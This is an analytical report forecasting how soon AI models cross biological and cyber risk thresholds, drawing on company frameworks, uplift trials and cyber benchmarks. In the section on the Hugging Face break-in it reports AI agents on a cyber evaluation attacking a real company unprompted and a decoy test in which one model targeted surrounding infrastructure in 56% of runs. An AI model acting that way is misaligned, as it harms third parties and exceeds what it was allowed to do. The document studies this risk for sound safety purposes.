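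Independent experts did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected that no AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Wish Pittsburgh's repost of a TIME article on the survey. OpenAI's o3 matched the best team by April 2025.

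At the recent pace of the ECI, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes 20 months. If each gain of that size is one turn, five years is three turns. The experts therefore expected the threshold to be at least three turns away, but OpenAI's next major release reached it.

| Forecast | Made | Expected wait | Turns implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: models could fill in every missing step, without safeguards | July 2023 | 2–3 years | 1.5–4 tenfold steps in effective compute | ASL-3 safeguards after 22 months, CB-1 probably crossed after 33 |
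| Surveyed experts: AI matches a top virology team on a test | Winter 2024–25 | More than 5 years | 3 or more | o3 did so by April 2025 |
| Amodei: ASL-3 | Early 2025 | Within the year | Less than 1 | ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 |
| OpenAI: upcoming models reach High | June 2025 | The next models | 1 at most | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 |

### Precautions and findings

Three of those outcomes depend on a company's own decision, which may be only a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out ASL-3 uplift, according to the model's *System card* (2025). In a trial where people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53, below the factor of five that Anthropic had set as the sign of significant risk. Epoch AI found this scale confusing. The comparison group scored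 25%, so a fivefold increase would require a score of 125%.

OpenAI's High classification was also a precaution. The company said it had no definitive evidence that either ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2026 it was still using the same careful wording, reporting that it was "treating" GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science work, as High.

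Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is closer to a finding. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's safety evaluations, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" because the model gives specific, usable information that may save even experts time. This is still Anthropic's judgement of its own model, and it concerns information rather than completed laboratory work. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic went back to saying that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and judged each time that the model fell short of CB-2.

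Eleven months passed between the precaution of May 2025 and the firmer judgement of April 2026, or nearly one Claude generation at the latest pace. People who warn that a threshold is "one more turn" away should therefore say whether they expect a company to tighten its safeguards or someone to demonstrate the ability.

### Written tests

The test in the expert survey was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures the ability to fix problems in virology experiments. It includes images and is meant to test practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. Virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialties, and o3 scored 44%. According to METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

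In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over those 29 months. At a steady rate, that is a little more than a doubling for each 17-month turn of the crank, near the bottom of Schmidt's range of two to four. The score can't keep growing at that rate, because it has reached 44% and one more doubling would take it to 88%.

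Most other results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that models know as much as specialists. RAND, an American research organisation, published a benchmark study in November 2025 in which leading models approached or exceeded expert performance in biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported the same year that models had overtaken people with PhDs at troubleshooting. It also found that models with access to tools could increasingly produce workable designs for parts of laboratory work. But whether models outperform experts depends on the test, even within a narrow skill such as troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% in 2026, below the expert baseline of 54%.

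Specialised models can outperform general ones. On OpenAI's private test of predicting the results of real laboratory experiments, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

None of these scores measure uplift, because the tests didn't involve people using the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some without. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, evidently because the beginners had to ask the questions and decide which answers to trust.

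*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, and that the one task on potentially dangerous skills produced the noisiest results. Both objections are fair, but a low score on tests this hard doesn't rule out expert-level performance, since the virologists scored only 22% on the VCT. The bigger limitation is that the participants did no lab work.

### The laboratory trial

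*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with 153 beginners. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

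Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction except on safety and the use of AI. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence representing the creation of a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task:

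| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |

The main result rests on four successes in the AI group and five in the comparison group, so one more success in the AI group would have removed nearly the whole difference. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

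Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked, and it finished cell culture about six days sooner. However, Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

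If success at each of the three core tasks were independent of success at the others, about 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, so it was largely the same few people who succeeded at each task. The average for all beginners may therefore be a poor guide to what the most able can do, and they would be the most likely to succeed at something dangerous.

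The models helped participants less than the written tests would suggest. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do hands-on work. The models often gave wrong answers on molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group did worse than the other group. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture.

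In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

The experts in the earlier survey underestimated AI on a written test, while these experts overestimated it in the laboratory. Forecasters therefore can't safely correct expert predictions in biology by assuming that experts underestimate AI, or that they overestimate it.

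The trial could also have missed part of what the models can do in practice. METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's senior authors, notes that people may need time to learn how to use a model well, and that other developers may take months to build useful tools around it. On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real attempt in that the organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

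### From ability to harm

Some researchers doubt that better models add much danger. Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that knowledge is only one of the things an attack requires. A person also needs hands-on skill, materials, equipment and the wish to cause mass death, and very few people have all of these. If knowledge was never the main obstacle, a model could score 100% on every written test and hardly change the risk.

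They also thought the early evidence was poor. In a 2023 exercise, small groups of students without scientific training used language models to research and plan a biological attack, but there was no comparison group without a model. RAND then ran a better experiment in which 45 participants worked in teams with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not produce significantly better plans.

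RAND's result is dated, though, because its teams used models that came before the reasoning models of late 2024 and often refused to help. The laboratory trial supports the sceptics much more strongly, since it used better models with the filters off. But it also weakens one part of their argument. Specialists had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with no teacher and no AI. Hands-on skill is a barrier, but experts don't seem to know very well which skills are hard. OpenAI accepts that materials and equipment are also barriers but says they are "not absolute".

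The most careful reply to the sceptics puts numbers on the whole chain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic. His yearly probability is, in outline, the product of three quantities:

people able to make the virus without being stopped × share who try each year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic

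Righetti then supposes that AI models enable an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because he assumes the newcomers are less inclined to try. In a given year, 0.06 in a million science graduates with AI help would attempt it, compared with 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory PhDs.

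Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti's 90% range for the probability with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so these figures are only a careful guess. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model estimated that the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, a similar ratio.

Both sides can be right about the facts they stress. In the calculation, intent is extremely rare and a lack of materials and skill stops most people, as the sceptics say. The danger still grows, because a small probability multiplied by a huge number of deaths is a lot of expected harm. The two sides disagree over how many people a model would make capable. Amodei's move from tens of thousands to tens of millions is roughly a thousandfold increase, about a hundred times Righetti's. If the increase is closer to the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for a single task, the added risk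 is small.

The trial's main result, taken as a ratio, had an upper limit of 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by that limit gives about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, so the main result alone can't quite exclude Righetti's threshold of a ten-point gain. The pooled analysis has an upper limit of 2.35 for the core tasks, which gives a gain of nine points. Righetti's threshold also refers to influenza, which is generally harder to make than the harmless virus in the trial. The models of mid-2025 were therefore very likely below his threshold, though the trial's upper limits are closer to it than "no significant difference" suggests.

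Safeguards change the risk as much as AI's abilities do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to evade and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A new generation of models can therefore add a dangerous capability without adding most of the risk, provided the safeguards hold.

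### The turns that remain

The laboratory trial gives a starting point for beginners but no rate of progress, because nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. With one measurement, the number of turns can only be a function of an assumption. Suppose the threshold is a 25% success rate on the core tasks, a result that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine. From 5.2%, that is a 4.8-fold increase. If each turn multiplies the success rate by g, the number of turns is ln 4.8 / ln g:

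| Gain per turn | Turns from mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.9 |
| 2 times | 2.3 |
| 4 times | 1.1 |

If a turn means a new whole version number, OpenAI and Anthropic had each completed about one of those turns by December 2026. With a fourfold gain per turn, their models would therefore be close to the threshold, but with a 1.5-fold gain they would need about three more turns to reach it.

The forecasters expected even slower progress. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. At that percentage growth rate, the figure would reach 25% around 2037, after nearly seven turns of 20 months each. The forecasters had just overestimated the effect of AI, and they may have overcorrected. They also thought that a rise to 25%, with the internet group still at 5%, would increase the yearly risk of a major human-caused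 outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Better evidence will always be somewhat out of date. Four people spent more than a year on the trial, which cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, or about half a turn at the latest pace. METR has proposed running such a trial every six months, which would reduce the delay and, more importantly, provide a second point for measuring a trend.

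Most of the evidence on experts and new weapons comes from Anthropic. It had people with PhDs in biology write plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those using Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. An earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 had shown a 1.97-fold gain, but on a different task, so the two results don't establish a trend. No published trial seems to have tested whether AI models help experts with laboratory work, even though experts would probably benefit first.

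In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have met the older wording of CB-2. Anthropic has used similar language shortly before a change of level in the past. In early 2025, Amodei said the company's models were starting to approach ASL-3, and the ASL-3 safeguards followed within months.

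The pattern had not repeated by the end of September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two forms, with extra safeguards for biology on Fable. Anthropic judged that this model, too, was below CB-2. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and notes that much of it depended on tests that people have to run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find dated from May.

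It would be unsurprising if Anthropic applied CB-2 as a precaution within the next whole-number generation, because it already struggles to rule the threshold out. Evidence that a model can replace the world's leading specialists will probably take longer. For known weapons, the firmer judgement came 11 months after the precautionary one, and new weapons are harder to test because nobody can check the designs by making them.

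## Counting the turns to a cyber threshold

OpenAI began treating one of its models as a serious cyber risk in February 2026, and seven months later it put GPT-6 Astra at the highest cyber risk level in its rules. Those seven months are about half the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6. No more turns are needed to reach this threshold, so anyone who still says "one or two" either means a harder threshold or is repeating an old forecast.

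### High, Critical and their equivalents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the same two levels for cybersecurity as for biology. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

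Roughly, High means many more of the attacks that already happen, and Critical means a threat with no clear precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In 2025, OpenAI's rule was to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

OpenAI hasn't always described High in the same way. Its December post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines a High model as one that can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems from previously unknown flaws, or help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion sounds more like Critical, so a reader who relied on it would have expected models to take longer to reach High than they did. The definitions may soon change again, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging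 Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Other companies word their thresholds differently. The examples below come from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support.

| Company | What a model has to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks that use them |
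| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind (Cyber Uplift Level 1) | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (Cyber 1) | Break into a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, from start to finish, automatically |
| Meta (Cyber 2) | Find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |

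The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus forming around two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that attack without human intervention. But nobody has settled how much help counts as "significant". The thresholds also barely cover skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage.

Meta's Cyber 2 threshold is unusual because it depends on how fast defenders work. If software makers learn to issue fixes sooner, a model could fall below the threshold even though an equally capable model crossed it a year earlier. A forecast of when a model will reach Cyber 2 therefore has to account for how quickly defenders will issue fixes.

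Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also includes a warning stage, called an alert threshold. Crossing it means that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This alert is the closest thing in a company's own rules to "one more turn", and Google can adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a model that had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 without reaching the level itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the same position, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

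### From High to Critical in seven months

Until February 2026, OpenAI tested each new programming model, including GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, and concluded that it fell short of the High threshold in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first that OpenAI treated as High.

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced flaws, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale it up or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each:

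- In professional capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI scores the model on whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.
- CVE-Bench consists of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI scores single attempts here, because it wants to know how reliable the model is.
- The Cyber Range is an imitation network in which the model has to complete a whole operation.

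The first two scoring rules give very different results. A model with an 11% chance of success on each attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. That may be good enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it is poor if every failure risks setting off an alarm.

A company's official level can change between two models that are almost equally good. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, but on the first two it did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex. The models tied on the capture-the-flag challenges, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench to its predecessor's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, though consistency was what GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked.

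OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and that passing the three tests was necessary but not sufficient. Outside testing supports this caution. *Model Evaluation*, by the testing laboratory Irregular, found that the model was strong on well-defined tasks but weak at long-range planning, and that it completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark.

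The next level, Critical, also began as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower. By 1 September it had decided, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model.

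The evidence was much stronger than in February. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two unreported flaws during the test. When experts tested Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, it found more unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

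The step from the High precaution to the Critical finding took 208 days. Here is how much of a turn that is under several definitions:

| Length of one turn | Share of a turn in 208 days |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, 33 months | 21% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, 29 months | 24% |
| A gain of 24 ECI points, about 20 months | 34% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6, 13 months | 53% |

OpenAI adopted the High classification in February 2026. If the next level had taken one turn at the older pace, Critical would have followed in the second half of 2028. The actual step may have been even shorter than seven months, because if GPT-5.3-Codex was not truly High, a later model was the first to reach that level.

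### How AISI measures progress

OpenAI's levels can't give a rate of progress, since a model either meets them or doesn't. AISI, the British government's testing body, has a continuous measure similar to METR's time horizon. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the method works like this:

1. AISI assembles a set of narrow cyber tasks, each of which asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system.
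2. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need. For over a third of the tasks, AISI timed experts at work, and for the rest it asked experts for estimates.
3. Each model attempts the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.
4. From the successes and failures, AISI calculates the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models in each period to get a doubling time.

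In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this an upper bound on the doubling time, so AISI already thought progress might be faster. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

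The two AISI estimates make a big difference to what one turn adds:

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | In 13 months | In 18 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.8 times | 6.8 times | 14 times | About 200 times |

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time at this work, and six tasks are very few. Still, even at the faster rate, this result would not have come before the second half of 2027.

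AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new trend or a single jump, and it can no longer find out with its current tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can complete, so it keeps the limit, knowing that this understates what they can do. Other testers have the same problem. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company had concluded by late 2025 that the public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Extending the trend past the middle of 2026 will require harder tests.

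### The 32-step network

AISI's more demanding test uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed every step in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second imitation network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done.

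The rise from 16 steps to 22 and the rise from no complete runs to three are largely the same improvement. The second seems more dramatic because complete runs are scored by the all-or-nothing rule that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many apparent leaps. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need 96.3% reliability at each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. To double its complete runs, the second version would then have needed only to cut its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%.

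Ten attempts is also a small sample. Even if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation. AISI concludes that a notable jump doesn't always need a new model release, and this one came without a change in the version number.

### Forecasts of cyber danger

OpenAI gave three public warnings in 2025 that enough time has passed to check:

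| Warning | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm | April 2025 | OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology after 3 months and in cyber after 10 |
| Models will cross High in cyber "in the near future" | November 2025 | OpenAI first treated a model as High in under 3 months |
| Each new model could reach High in cyber | 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex fell short, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High after 57 days |

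The second comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* and the third from the December post on cyber resilience. All three were right, though only the third was at all precise. In December OpenAI could cite a rise in its models' capture-the-flag scores from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, all within one numbered generation. Some of the rise may come from the newer model's ability to work for longer, since it was the first OpenAI model trained to condense its earlier work and continue for millions of tokens.

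Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) covers the December warning and mentions a similar one about bioweapons from June 2025. Both warnings came less than two months before the High label, though in each case OpenAI itself decided to apply it.

Schmidt's remarks of November 2024 are harder to judge, because he gave no number of turns for attacks through previously unknown flaws. If he meant that they would arrive within the two or three turns he expected in five years, he was about right on the number of turns but overestimated the time. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6, two whole version numbers, and 22 months after he spoke it declared that its model could find and exploit such flaws.

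People who extrapolated from public data underestimated AI progress, unlike the experts who expected too much of AI in the laboratory. AISI warned against reading its trends as predictions, but anyone who extrapolated from either of its doubling times would have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

### Why cyber overtook biology

Biology was ahead of cyber at first. Models overtook PhD-level biologists on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024, whereas the first model to complete an expert-level cyber task came in 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, seven months before any of its models reached High in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* lists that model as High in biology but below High in cyber.

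Cyber capabilities then advanced faster. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, the success rate rose from zero before April 2025 to 73% for Mythos Preview a year later. OpenAI found a model to be Critical in cyber in September 2026. In biology, it was still treating GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, nine months after it first used the High label.

One reason is that quick, automatic feedback helps reinforcement learning. Software can immediately confirm whether a model has retrieved the hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge, but most practical work in biology has no such check. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two AI models graded laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, and scientists then had to test some of them in a real laboratory to confirm that the scores were meaningful.

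Physical work matters even more, because a model that can operate a computer can carry out a cyber operation itself, at machine speed, and copies of it can work on many targets. In biology, somebody has to follow the instructions by hand. AISI found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the trial with 153 beginners, AI gave no significant advantage in completing the laboratory work. The two results are only loosely comparable because they concern different tasks and models, but they fit the idea that progress slows when physical work is required.

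Cyber skill is also close to what developers sell. Companies train models hard on programming because customers pay for it, and a model that understands software well enough to repair it can usually find its weaknesses. When OpenAI first said Astra might be Critical, it reported advances in programming and cybersecurity together. In biology, the equivalent commercial pressure favors scientific research, where progress depends on slow experiments.

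Part of the gap may come from differences in the available evidence, though. A developer can test whether a model can attack hardened software by letting it try on the company's own machines, and can then report the flaws so that others can fix them. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model enables an expert to make a new pathogen by having the expert make one. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra in 25 days, while Anthropic took 11 months to go from a precaution to a firmer judgement on known biological weapons. History also provides less guidance in biology. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report*, Google calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. OpenAI had enough past cyberattacks to work out which skills to test.

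So the official levels may overstate the difference in capability. But automatic checking and the lack of physical steps are real advantages, and a new generation of models will not remove them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working on a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. Axios reports that the model behind them was unreleased, and OpenAI says it was not Astra.

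This incident is in some ways better evidence of ability than any benchmark, because Hugging Face is a real company, and nobody had built its systems to be solvable or told the agents to attack them. OpenAI had not placed the model involved at Critical, its highest level. The first model it placed there was Astra, about seven weeks after the harm to Hugging Face.

It is still a single incident, so it gives no success rate and doesn't show how the same agents would have done against a bank or a power company. The agents were also running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, which OpenAI believes, based on later testing, would have prevented the break-in. That is reassuring about ordinary customers, but less so about tests inside the company or a stolen model.

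The incident also depended on what the model was inclined to do. OpenAI later added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it couldn't solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. Greater ability therefore doesn't always make this kind of accident more likely. However, one test modelled on one past incident can't cover every situation, as the reported problems with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra suggest.

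A malicious user supplies the intention, so the danger from misuse depends on the model's ability and whether its safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Networks without defenders

The usual objection to results like The Last Ones is that nobody is defending the network, and AISI raises it too. Its imitation networks have no staff watching for intruders and few tools to detect them, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. OpenAI's Cyber Range has the same weakness. Slater thinks testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment, though his company sells more realistic testing.

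A simple calculation suggests that defenders could greatly reduce a model's chance of success. Suppose a model would finish all 32 steps 60% of the time on an undefended network, and that defenders have a 5% chance of catching and stopping it at each step. Its chance of getting through undetected is 0.95^32, or 19%, so its overall chance of success falls from 60% to about 12%. If the chance of detection at each step is 10%, the overall chance of success falls to 2%.

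But an attacker with enough computing power can try many targets. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, attacking ten similar networks would give a 71% chance of at least one success. Defences that protect one organisation fairly well may not protect a whole industry from an attacker that can keep trying. The calculation assumes that defenders learn nothing from the first attempts, so it overstates the risk if they share warnings quickly.

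The newer evidence weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Astra succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Hugging Face was a live target, but neither case tested a model against a good security team that was expecting it. AISI is building networks with active monitoring and real-time response. Until successive models have been tested on such networks, nobody can say how many turns away that threshold is, or whether models have already reached it.

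### Gains for defenders

Another objection is that defenders get the same models. A company can use one to search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. In one small example, OpenAI began reporting the two previously unknown flaws Astra found to the people who maintain the software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. Epoch AI also relays sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release.

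The sceptics are right that a capability doesn't immediately lead to disaster. But the absence of a catastrophe is better evidence about the whole system of models, safeguards and defenders than about what GPT-5.5 can do. OpenAI released the model with safeguards, and a few months without a catastrophe can't rule out a rare but very damaging attack.

Finding flaws is also only half of a defender's job. Someone has to write a fix, test it and get it onto every affected machine. If attackers learn of flaws at a steady rate, the number they can use at any moment is roughly

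flaws found per month × months until users install the fix

Suppose attackers find 10 flaws a month and each takes two months to fix. They then have about 20 to use at a time. If AI raises the rate to 100 a month and also halves the time to fix each flaw, they have about 100, five times as many as before.

This situation need not last beyond the transition. A piece of software contains a limited number of flaws, so if defenders search first, attackers will find fewer left to exploit. The timing depends less on the next generation of models than on how quickly software makers issue fixes and users install them.

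## Allowing for the spread of access

A forecast that a dangerous capability is "one turn away" can refer to any of three dates. The first is when a model with the capability exists, inside a company or among selected customers. The second is when the public can use such a model, usually with safeguards. The third is when someone with bad intentions can use the capability without safeguards, most simply by downloading an open-weight model that has it. In 2025 and 2026, companies typically held a model for two weeks to four months before release, and open-weight models took roughly another three to eight months to match it.

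### Before the public release

Outsiders seldom learn when a new model first works, so most of the known gaps are minimums:

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use at Anthropic weeks before 7 April 2026 | None planned at the time | Open-ended |
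| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discussed its risks on 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Partners had it on 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | At least 13 days |

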